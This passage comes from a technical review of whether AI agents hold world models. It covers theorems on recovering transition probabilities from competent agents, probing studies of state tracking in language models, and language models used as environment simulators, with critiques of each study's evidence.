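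In general, the errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small. The method can miss weak causal links but never adds false ones. When Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, the method recovered the graph much more accurately than guessing would, even from agents with fairly high regret.

### Many goals in one environment

The theorem about shifts doesn't cover actions that change the environment, such as moving on a grid or editing a file, so it leaves out most of what language-model agents do. Richens and colleagues allow actions to change the environment's state, but they keep its rules fixed and vary the goal.

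The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state in full. The transition probabilities never change, at least two actions are available, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a sequence of such goals is the number of sub-goals in it, so "get the key, then open the door, then reach G" has depth 3. A compound goal joins several sequences with "or".

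The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best agent succeeds).

If the best agent could succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate each transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Writing P for the true value and P̂ for the estimate,

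|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate improves as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals. For P = 0.3, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires a perfect agent to handle goals of depth 169. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent would have to maintain that success rate on goals up to depth 1,681.

### Recovering a probability of 0.3

Suppose a stiff lock opens on 30% of attempts and then locks itself again. To recover the 0.3, the experimenter offers the agent a compound goal with two alternatives:

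- take action a first, then try the lock ten times, with at most k openings
- take action b first, then try the lock ten times, with more than k openings.

The agent can't influence how many of the ten attempts succeed. It can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first action shows its choice. The experimenter repeats the question with increasing values of k.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first action |
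|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | b |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | b |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | b |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | a |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | a |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. (One version of the algorithm subtracts half a step and returns 0.25.) Each of the ten attempts counts as two sub-goals, getting to the lock to try it and obtaining the required outcome. Adding the first action gives a depth of 21, and the formula's maximum error at that depth is 0.145. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the full transition rule.

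Even an agent with a fairly high failure rate must switch at the same point. Switching at k = 2 would give an agent a 38.3% chance of success instead of 61.7%, a failure rate of 0.38, so any agent with a lower failure rate must switch at 3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

The method misses rare outcomes. If the lock opened on only 1% of attempts, the agent would choose "at most 0 openings" straight away, and the estimate would be zero. A competent agent therefore does not need to know about a fault that corrupts one in every hundred saved files, unless its goals are deep enough for the fault to matter.

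Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm on agents trained for 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as training increased. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. But each agent planned with an explicit model it had learned from its training steps, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model an agent already has, not that agents built without one acquire it.

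### Where the result stops

The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next state. To open the lock in one move, such an agent needs to know that turning the key works more often than kicking the door, but not whether turning it works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent performs perfectly on all such "myopic" goals, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability. They consider an environment where every action has the same effect. Every choice there is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any value. A language-model agent is not myopic in this sense merely because the model writes one token at a time. The theorem can still apply if the agent can achieve goals that take several steps.

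Transition probabilities also leave some causal relations undetermined. Suppose pressing a button starts a pump and turns on a warning light within the same step. The pump may trigger the light, or the light's circuit may power the pump. The transition probabilities and the best plan for every goal are the same in both cases. But if someone removes the light, only an agent that knows which one drives the other can tell whether the pump will still start. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Transition probabilities do capture effects that come a step later, such as how picking up a key changes the effect of the next push on a door.

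### Randomness and hidden states

Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random and seldom see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that randomise their choices, the guarantee holds only if the failure rate is below one half. Otherwise an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. For a probability of 0.3, a hundred attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

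The same guarantee holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if all states look identical to it. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in the proof, the agent places its bet with its first action and can then wander at random. It will eventually return to the lock, has no time limit, and may achieve the goal without detecting that it has. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true state, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

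Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most three openings in ten attempts" covers many possible sequences of successes and failures, but in the new proof the agent chooses between just two sequences, such as opening the lock once or failing several times in a row. If the true probability of opening the lock is 0.3, three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, so a perfect agent bets on three failures but not on four. Those two choices are enough to place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

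### Do real agents meet the premises?

Neither theorem fully covers an agent that acts over many steps in an environment whose rules may change. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the environment, and the other theorem assumes that the rules stay fixed. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to actions that do affect the environment, since their assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they have not proved it.

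The regret condition is also demanding. It applies to every mixture of interventions, including those on variables the agent never sees, so no finite set of tests can establish that an agent meets it. Existing results give reason to doubt that agents do. In *ICLWorld*, GPT-6 Astra often succeeded under one version of the rules but not under all three, although clumsy execution may explain some of these failures. Results from the random 20-state environment suggest that a weaker condition might be enough, but so far the evidence comes only from experiments in small environments.

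Most agents also face a narrow range of goals. Users ask a coding agent to make tests pass, for example, not to make a command fail exactly three times in ten. Its success rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how it would handle the second request. The proof needs only a small set of such goals for each transition, but an agent must be good at that set or an equivalent one.

The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, because it relies on returning to the same state many times. The small grid violates this requirement, since the agent can never put the key back or lock the door again. Sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file also violates it. The proof therefore does not apply where an action can happen only once. Restarting the task would restore this condition in a simulator, but not in ordinary use.

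Even where the premises hold, the conclusion is about what someone could work out from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues argue that the information must also be in the activations, because the activations determine the policy. But it need not be in any one place. The 0.3 came from comparing answers to several bets, and a lookup table with the entries "k = 2: b" and "k = 3: a" would have given the same answers.

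The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that a table covering all of them would soon be impossibly large, and an agent that could handle them all would need something more compact. But the proofs use only a few of those goals, and a table could cover those. An internal model is a plausible explanation of broad competence, but the theorems don't show that an agent has one in the stronger senses of "represent". Richens and colleagues note that they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

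If a language-model agent's prompt contains a manual with the transition rules, the experimenter may recover those rules from the agent's choices even though the model learned nothing about them in training.

### Accurate routes and an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model can succeed without a coherent picture of its environment. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths calculated after randomly changing the length of each street, and a third from random walks.

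By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Almost 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route on 97% of new trips.

Legal next steps are weak evidence of a causal model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without checking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of states. Two states can also allow the same next move but differ in what they allow many moves later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other.

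Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression score measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction scores measure whether it finds the continuations that are valid from one state but not from another. They also tested detours by randomly replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

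| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

They also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors can't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

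The study also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21, so it often judged new statements differently after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. These models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to how current models would perform, but the results show that general-purpose language models can also be accurate without being coherent.

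### Accurate orbits and no law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by some of the same researchers, tests what a model carries over to a new task. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets in orbit. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

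The study's Othello test used random labels for each board, and the researchers ran the same test on a line with five positions. On the line, a transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for giving similar treatment to sequences that led to the same position, while a network without the original training scored 0.27. On Othello, they scored 0.70 and 0.71 respectively, so learning to predict legal moves had not improved the score.

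The models tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to write out the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This resembles the result about myopic agents, in that a task concerning only the next step rewards knowing what matters for that step.

### Do these results contradict the theorems?

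These results don't contradict the theorem, because none of these models meets its premises. The route planners accept only a destination, which is a goal of depth 1, and at that depth the bound sets no limit on error because n − 1 is zero. Every turn in Manhattan has a certain outcome, so P(1 − P) is zero, and the bound implies that any agent with a failure rate below 1 on deep enough goals must have an exactly correct map. The models' incoherent maps are therefore evidence that they lack that breadth of competence, and the collapse in their performance after a few detours is further evidence.

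The random-walk model is the hardest case because it handled detours well but failed the compression test for half of the states. However, the detour result is lenient, since any legal route to the destination counts as a success. The compression test is much stricter. It counts against the model any continuation whose turns all have a probability above 1% after one route but not after the other, so a model can fail often and still rarely take a wrong turn.

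The orbit model is closer to the setting of the theorem about shifts, because its predictions don't alter the planets. But the study tested its accuracy only on new solar systems from the same simulator. Low regret would also require accurate predictions after interventions, such as a change in the sun's mass halfway through an orbit. The study also measured what the model learned from a few new examples, whereas the theorem is about what the model's existing behaviour contains.

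A more direct test of the theorems would give a language-model agent the same goals that the theorems use. The two-sequence bets that Cifuentes uses are short enough to state in a prompt, and the locks could be simulated. The agent would have to learn the odds from experience, because if the prompt stated them, the agent could choose its bets by arithmetic alone.

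## Tracking the current state

An agent can know every rule of a task and still fail because it is wrong about the current state. Harnesses differ in how much state tracking they leave to the model. Some include the full current state in every prompt, so the model only has to read it. Others give the starting state and the result of each action, and the model has to work out the current state from these.

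### A blurred map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues studied the easier case, in which every prompt contained the whole current grid. They gave gpt-oss-20b square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells, ranging from open floor to full mazes, and the model reasoned briefly before choosing one of four moves. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

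The researchers recorded the model's activations for three tokens at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every cell gives a decoded map of the grid, which they call a cognitive map.

A two-layer probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It worked best on activations from the middle of the network. Depending on grid size, it found 83% to 99% of goal cells and 72% to 100% of agent cells, but it missed many more of the walls. It also labelled neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, which blurred the map. When the researchers took only the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal, it was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The decoded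 map is accurate enough to show the general direction of the goal, but not the way around the walls.

A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map in a non-linear form. The probe's design could also explain the low score. This probe adds a contribution from the activations to a separate contribution from the coordinates, so on any one grid, each type of cell can occupy only a single unbroken patch of the decoded map. It could not reproduce scattered walls even if the activations contained a perfect map. The linear probes for Othello avoided this problem by using separate weights for each square.

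A probe given only the coordinates would also have been a useful comparison. In the study's sample grids, every cell along the edge is a wall, so a probe can classify those cells from their coordinates alone.

After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode. The average error in estimates of the distance to the goal also fell slightly, from 3.16 steps to 2.67. A model that has settled on a move needs a map less at that point in the text. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model hasn't lost the information and can read it again at later tokens.

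### Does the agent act on the decoded map?

An agent with a mistaken map of the grid may make a wrong move that would be sensible if the map were correct. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% in grids with few obstacles. They conclude that an inaccurate picture of the grid, rather than a failure to pursue the goal, explains a substantial share of the errors.

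The 57.9% figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If the goal is below and to the right of the agent on an open grid, both DOWN and RIGHT are optimal. An unrelated map would therefore make a wrong move look right about half the time. The highest figures came from grids with few obstacles, where this is most likely to happen.

Other results suggest that the model used information that the probe did not recover. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the true grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the map the probe decoded. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid, compared with 61.1% on the largest grids.

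Arghal and colleagues suspect that choosing a single position each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. Part of that increase is automatic, though, because almost any move is optimal for at least one position when several are allowed.

They tested the link more directly with patching experiments. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They then copied activations from one run into the other at a single layer, trying the tokens of the grid, those just before the reasoning and those just after it. None of the 456 patches changed the agent's move.

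Patching every layer at once did change the move, but only at the grid's own tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing the grid's tokens at every layer is almost the same as rewriting the grid in the prompt, and replacing the token before the answer may only copy a move the model has already chosen. Patches at the tokens just before the reasoning, where the probe decoded the map, had no effect. The model can attend to the grid again while it reasons, so it may never use the decoded map.

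### What a full view leaves untested

Everything on the decoded map was already in the prompt, so the map is not a learned world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it. The probe results show that the model gathers information about part of the grid into a few tokens at the end of the prompt, and that it preserves the positions of the agent and the goal more reliably than those of the walls. The results don't show that the model can keep track of the state, because each new prompt gives the correct current state.

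Arghal and colleagues also tested agents on grids with hidden cells, where the agent could see only three cells around it. Cells it had seen stayed visible, and the prompt included its past moves. Even so, gpt-oss-20b retraced its path, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. Neither more reasoning nor keeping the earlier reasoning in the conversation solved this. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, did not walk into walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models' reasoning text was almost entirely about the current position and left out past moves.

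The researchers describe these problems without giving failure rates, and stronger models have appeared since. But the models had access to the map of explored cells throughout, and they failed to use this record of where they had already been.

### Attaching facts to the right objects

An agent that tracks two doors must know which one is open, not only that one is. Researchers call this binding. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied it in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using short texts that gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people in sentences such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru."

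Their method first uses linear probes to detect names and attributes at individual tokens. It then pairs each attribute with a name by comparing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in their activations. The output is a list of facts such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). To check that the model, Tulu-2-13b, used those 50 dimensions, the researchers swapped the values in them between two names. The model then answered questions as if the two people had exchanged countries. The swap also worked with a third person in the text, although the researchers had found the dimensions using texts about two people.

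After training on simple template sentences, the probes recovered all six facts in 97% of new template texts, 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations of the stories. Most errors were partial. The number of facts in both the decoded and true lists, divided by the number in either list, averaged 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the translations.

When a text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave the correct set of facts for only 7% of template texts, while the probes recovered the correct set for 98%. An agent that gives a wrong answer about its situation may still have the right facts in its activations. However, the facts in these texts never change, so the experiment tests whether a model can read a state but not whether it can update one.

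### What remains after the state changes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added state changes to the task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe some objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a question about what one box contains. If the model updated a representation of all the boxes as their contents changed, a probe at the last token should be able to locate every object.

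For CodeLlama-13B, such probes placed fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly, where chance was about 12%. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. The model therefore seems to collect the relevant facts only once the question appears. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that it processed the changes in order from one layer to the next.

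This method involves a shortcut that can fail. An instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" leaves a tag on the word "jar", which makes "jar" a less likely answer for every box. The shortcut always gave the right result in the original test because no two boxes held the same object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if the prompt put the hat in Box 3 and then included an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. On such prompts, CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated the hat as gone from Box 3 in 84% of tests, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag corrected 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

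A related mistake is to treat an object as missing after the prompt has removed it and then put it back. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake 62% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. Both models are old, and newer ones may not use this shortcut. But an agent with the same fault could try to delete a file from the wrong folder, get an error, and then treat the real file as deleted.

In 2024, researchers studied what information a language model keeps about the state of a task while it plans a series of changes. In their text game, a gripper moves along a row of containers and rearranges the objects in them. The prompt gave the starting arrangement and the goal, and the model wrote out all the actions, so it had to infer every state in between. The researchers described each state at several levels of detail, based on what the facts are needed for. The most detailed description included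 the containers' names, which no action affects. The next omitted the names but still located every object, which is enough to predict the effect of any action. Coarser descriptions held only what an agent needs to judge how good each action is, or to choose the next one.

The following scores are for Llama 2 13B, before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Random guessing scores 0, and a perfect score is 100.

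| Fact decoded | What it is needed for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | Full description only | 21 | 18 |
| Current location of every object | Predicting the effect of any action | 4 | 8 |
| Position of the gripper | Predicting effects and judging actions | 17 | 98 |
| Objects within reach | Judging actions | 44 | 91 |
| Containers still to visit | Judging actions | 0 | 59 |
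| Next object to handle | Choosing the next action | 12 | 80 |
| Direction of that object | Choosing the next action | 18 | 92 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate from 3% to 88%. It also made the facts that the plan depended on much easier to decode, but barely changed how easily the other facts could be decoded. In a model trained on a variant where the gripper also had to paint objects, the activations showed whether an object within reach still lacked a given colour, but the full list of colours could not be decoded.

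A probe could still recover the locations of the other objects, with a score of 96, from the activations of the words that named them. This fits the results of Tang and colleagues. Details stay with the words that introduced them, and the token where the model acts or answers holds mainly what the model needs at that moment. Othello-GPT may have kept the whole board at every move because a move's legality can depend on discs anywhere on the board.

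A model of this kind can still respond to a new goal, but only by going back to the earlier text. If the harness has removed that text, the model no longer has access to the details.

### The same maze in two formats

If a model forms a general picture of a maze, the way the prompt describes the maze should make little difference. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a list of every pair of connected cells, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", with a drawing of the maze that used one character per cell. The models had to write the whole route at once, and only an exact match with the reference route counted as correct.

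The table gives the share of mazes that each model solved when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, drawing | 7 × 7, list | 7 × 7, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on format-specific methods instead of an abstract understanding of space. The results for three of the four models do rule out equal skill in both formats. But a list of connections states which moves are possible, whereas a model has to work them out from a drawing. A model could fail at that step and still form a usable representation of the space from the list.

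The scores for drawings are also suspiciously similar across models. On the 5 × 5 mazes, models from four companies all scored between 26% and 34% with drawings, but between 30% and 86% with lists. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step reasoning raised the score for lists from 8% to 86% but left the score for drawings at 34%. Something in the drawings or the scoring may have limited every model. gpt-oss-20b did much better with drawings in the experiments by Arghal and colleagues, where each cell was one token and the model chose one move at a time. However, those experiments measured accuracy per move, and choosing a correct move is easier than producing a complete route.

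The models in the maze study also answered four questions about distances in one maze, the last of which repeated the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini usually solved the repeated question from scratch. Claude Haiku 4.5 referred to its earlier analysis, and DeepSeek-Chat often gave just the answer. In a second test, an earlier distance could have helped with a new question. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes mentioned its previous search, but the other three models did not.

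Li and colleagues treat repeated work as a sign that the models do not build up knowledge of the maze, but this is weak evidence because a model with a correct map can still recalculate a distance. Their "semantic coverage" scores of 96% to 99% measure how similar two pieces of reasoning text are, whether or not the facts in them are right, so they don't measure spatial understanding. They acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that the models may encode the maze internally.

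### When a written record goes wrong

An agent can also keep the state in a written record. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built an agent that makes three model calls at each step. The Planner reads the record and chooses an action, and the Updater revises the record after seeing the result. A third call checks the action for errors but cannot change anything. A simulator keeps the true state, so the researchers could compare it with the record at every step.

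The tasks varied in state size, which is the number of things to track, such as rooms, containers and objects, and in state dependency, which is the number of preconditions that link an action or sub-goal to the current state. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at size 5, succeeded less often at size 10, and always failed at sizes 20 and 40. In a navigation task, larger state size and greater dependency both reduced success. In a task where tools needed each other's outputs, greater dependency caused failures even at size 5.

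Song and Cai compare this drop to water reaching its boiling point. They argue that if small errors merely accumulated, success would decline gradually. But accumulated errors can also cause a steep drop. If a task takes 40 steps and any error ruins it, an agent with a 1% error rate per step succeeds 67% of the time, while one with a 5% error rate succeeds only 13%. The sizes in the main test also doubled from one setting to the next, which makes any decline look more sudden. Song and Cai chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because a pilot had already shown a large drop there.

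In a finer scan of the puzzle, the drop came at about size 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. It came later for GPT-4o mini than for the larger GPT-4o, although Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the boundary later. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these sizes are weak evidence of what current agents can track.

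They also asked whether the record or the actions failed first. They counted the record as failed once its average agreement with the true state over recent steps fell below half. Across the three tasks and two models, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of the collapsed runs they compared, with a median lead of two steps. Both failed at the same step in another 22% to 26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the puzzle, agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action.

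Song and Cai call this record the agent's world model, but it is text that one model call writes and another reads. This design partly determines the order of failure. If the Updater writes that a box is in the kitchen when it is in the hall, the Planner will eventually try to pick it up in the kitchen. The result shows that the Planner seldom made the first mistake while its record was still mostly right, but it doesn't show what the model's activations contained, or that an agent without such a record would fail in the same order. A stronger test would replace the record with the true state at every step and see whether the agent still collapsed.

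### Activations, reasoning text and external records

The model computes its activations from the text in its context, so activations alone cannot carry a fact from one call to the next. While the full history remains in the context, the model can work out the current state again each time, and a mistake in one turn need not affect the next. But this gets harder as the history grows. In CodeLlama-13B, the signal linking a removed object to its particular box weakened as the number of operations increased.

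Reasoning text can help by putting a conclusion into words that the model can use when generating every later token. Tang and colleagues suggest that it divides a long history into shorter stretches, over which the signals remain strong. In the maze tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5 × 5 mazes presented as lists when it had to answer directly, but 78% when it reasoned first. Other researchers found that text maps helped models on multi-step tasks mainly because the models had to construct the maps themselves. Reasoning text is less dependable as long-term memory because harnesses often delete it between turns and it may be incomplete.

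An external record lasts as long as the harness keeps it, and anyone can read or change it. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses programs instead of a model call to update the record.

For household tasks in ALFWorld, the programs in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* keep a record of the agent's location, the places it has searched, what it is carrying and the phase of the task. They discard each observation after extracting what matters. For seven of the eight groups of fields in the record, hiding the group significantly reduced success, by up to 36.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the agent uses the record, although it had few other sources for the same facts.

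The main weakness of a record is that its errors also persist. A model that rereads the full history can still find that the box is in the hall, but one that reads only the record will keep looking in the kitchen until something corrects the entry. In Song and Cai's experiments, the record deteriorated even though the Updater received a new observation after every action. An agent may therefore need to check the whole state from time to time. A coding agent, for example, can list the files in a folder before changing them.

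## Predicting the effects of actions

Even an agent that knows the current state exactly needs a transition model, which predicts what an action will do, to look ahead. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a policy, which chooses actions but doesn't predict their results.

An agent can choose good actions without being able to predict their effects, and vice versa. On the small grid, the agent with the memorised route makes the best move every time, but its table doesn't include what would happen if the agent pushed against the door without the key. A perfect transition model gives the result of every move from every cell, but to choose a move, an agent also needs a goal and a way of searching through possible sequences.

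### Language models as next-observation predictors

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, add the observation to the transition rule, since the state itself may be hidden:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

A language model in the role of the environment predicts only the observation:

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p_θ(· | d, hₜ, aₜ).

Here d is a description of the environment, hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to oₜ, and θ is the model's parameters. The model is still trained on transcripts with ordinary next-token prediction, but it learns to produce only the environment's part.

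The state s appears in the first formula but not in the second. Long and colleagues show why this matters with the following example of deleting the file report.txt from a folder with two files.

| Step | Command | Printed output | Files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` | notes.txt, report.txt | notes.txt, report.txt |
| 2 | `rm report.txt` | nothing | notes.txt |
| 3 | `cat report.txt` | error: no such file | notes.txt |

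The correct prediction at step 2 is no output. A model gets this right if it has registered the deletion or if it has only learned that `rm` usually prints nothing. Step 3 distinguishes these cases, because a model that missed the deletion would invent the contents of a report.

If a command in step 2 deletes a file, a language model at step 3 can infer from that command that the file is gone. If step 2 had instead run a script called cleanup.sh whose contents never appeared on screen, the history would be compatible with several states, and the best possible prediction would divide its probability among them.

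### From one step to a whole task

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as simulators at three levels: accuracy over one step and consistency over many; the effects of data, model size and unfamiliar conditions; and the benefit to agents. The five environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a shopping site) and StableToolBench (software tools).

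Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were trained to predict the environment's next response. The training data for every environment except StableToolBench came from 40,000 to 70,000 runs with GPT-4o as the agent. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task had succeeded.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
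|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Li and colleagues take the improvement from three examples as a sign that language models already know how environments behave. But a model can hardly learn the rules of a laboratory from three examples, and exact matching penalises any difference in wording, so much of the improvement may come from learning the environment's phrasing. Exact matching also makes the zero scores on StableToolBench weak evidence of what the model knows.

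The trained simulators learned more than the details of particular homes. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real game, even with new layouts and new types of room. However, the simulator received a full description of each starting state, including what was in the cupboards, so it only had to apply the rules of the game.

In a test of whole tasks, where small errors can accumulate, an agent acted inside the simulator and its actions were then replayed in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. With the Qwen simulator, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. A shopping site's search results depend on its catalogue, which a simulator cannot deduce from the query. When the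 simulation began with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio in WebShop rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

The ratio also depended on which agent was acting. In SciWorld it was 0.90 for GPT-4o, whose runs supplied the training data, but 0.70 for the weaker GPT-4o mini. A competent agent seldom tries foolish actions, so its runs provide little of the data a simulator needs to predict their effects. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training runs, replacing GPT-4o's runs with a mixture from four agents, none of them GPT-4o mini, raised GPT-4o mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

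### A consistent simulation of the wrong world

Long and colleagues ran the same replay test with a simulator that had a prompt but no special training. In the real ALFWorld, their agent completed 93% of tasks. Inside the simulator it completed 97%, but only 3% of those action sequences worked when replayed in the real game.

In one run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which the game doesn't support. The real game would have left the box in the agent's hands, but the simulator reported a successful placement. Its later outputs were consistent with that error, so the agent completed the task only in the simulation. If the agent often used "put", this one mistake about the game's vocabulary could explain much of the drop from 97% to 3%. The simulator might still predict fairly well what happens when a box is actually put down.

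Trace2Env keeps an explicit record of the state. At each step, a language model consults a reference work compiled from past runs, then proposes an observation and a list of changes to the state. Ordinary code checks the proposal before storing the changes. With Trace2Env, the agent completed 88% of the ALFWorld tasks in simulation, and 85% of the sequences succeeded on replay. The simulated success rate was lower than with the prompted simulator because Trace2Env correctly rejected some actions.

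### Checking an action before taking it

A simulator could help an agent avoid mistakes it can't undo. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so Li and colleagues had the agent simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%.

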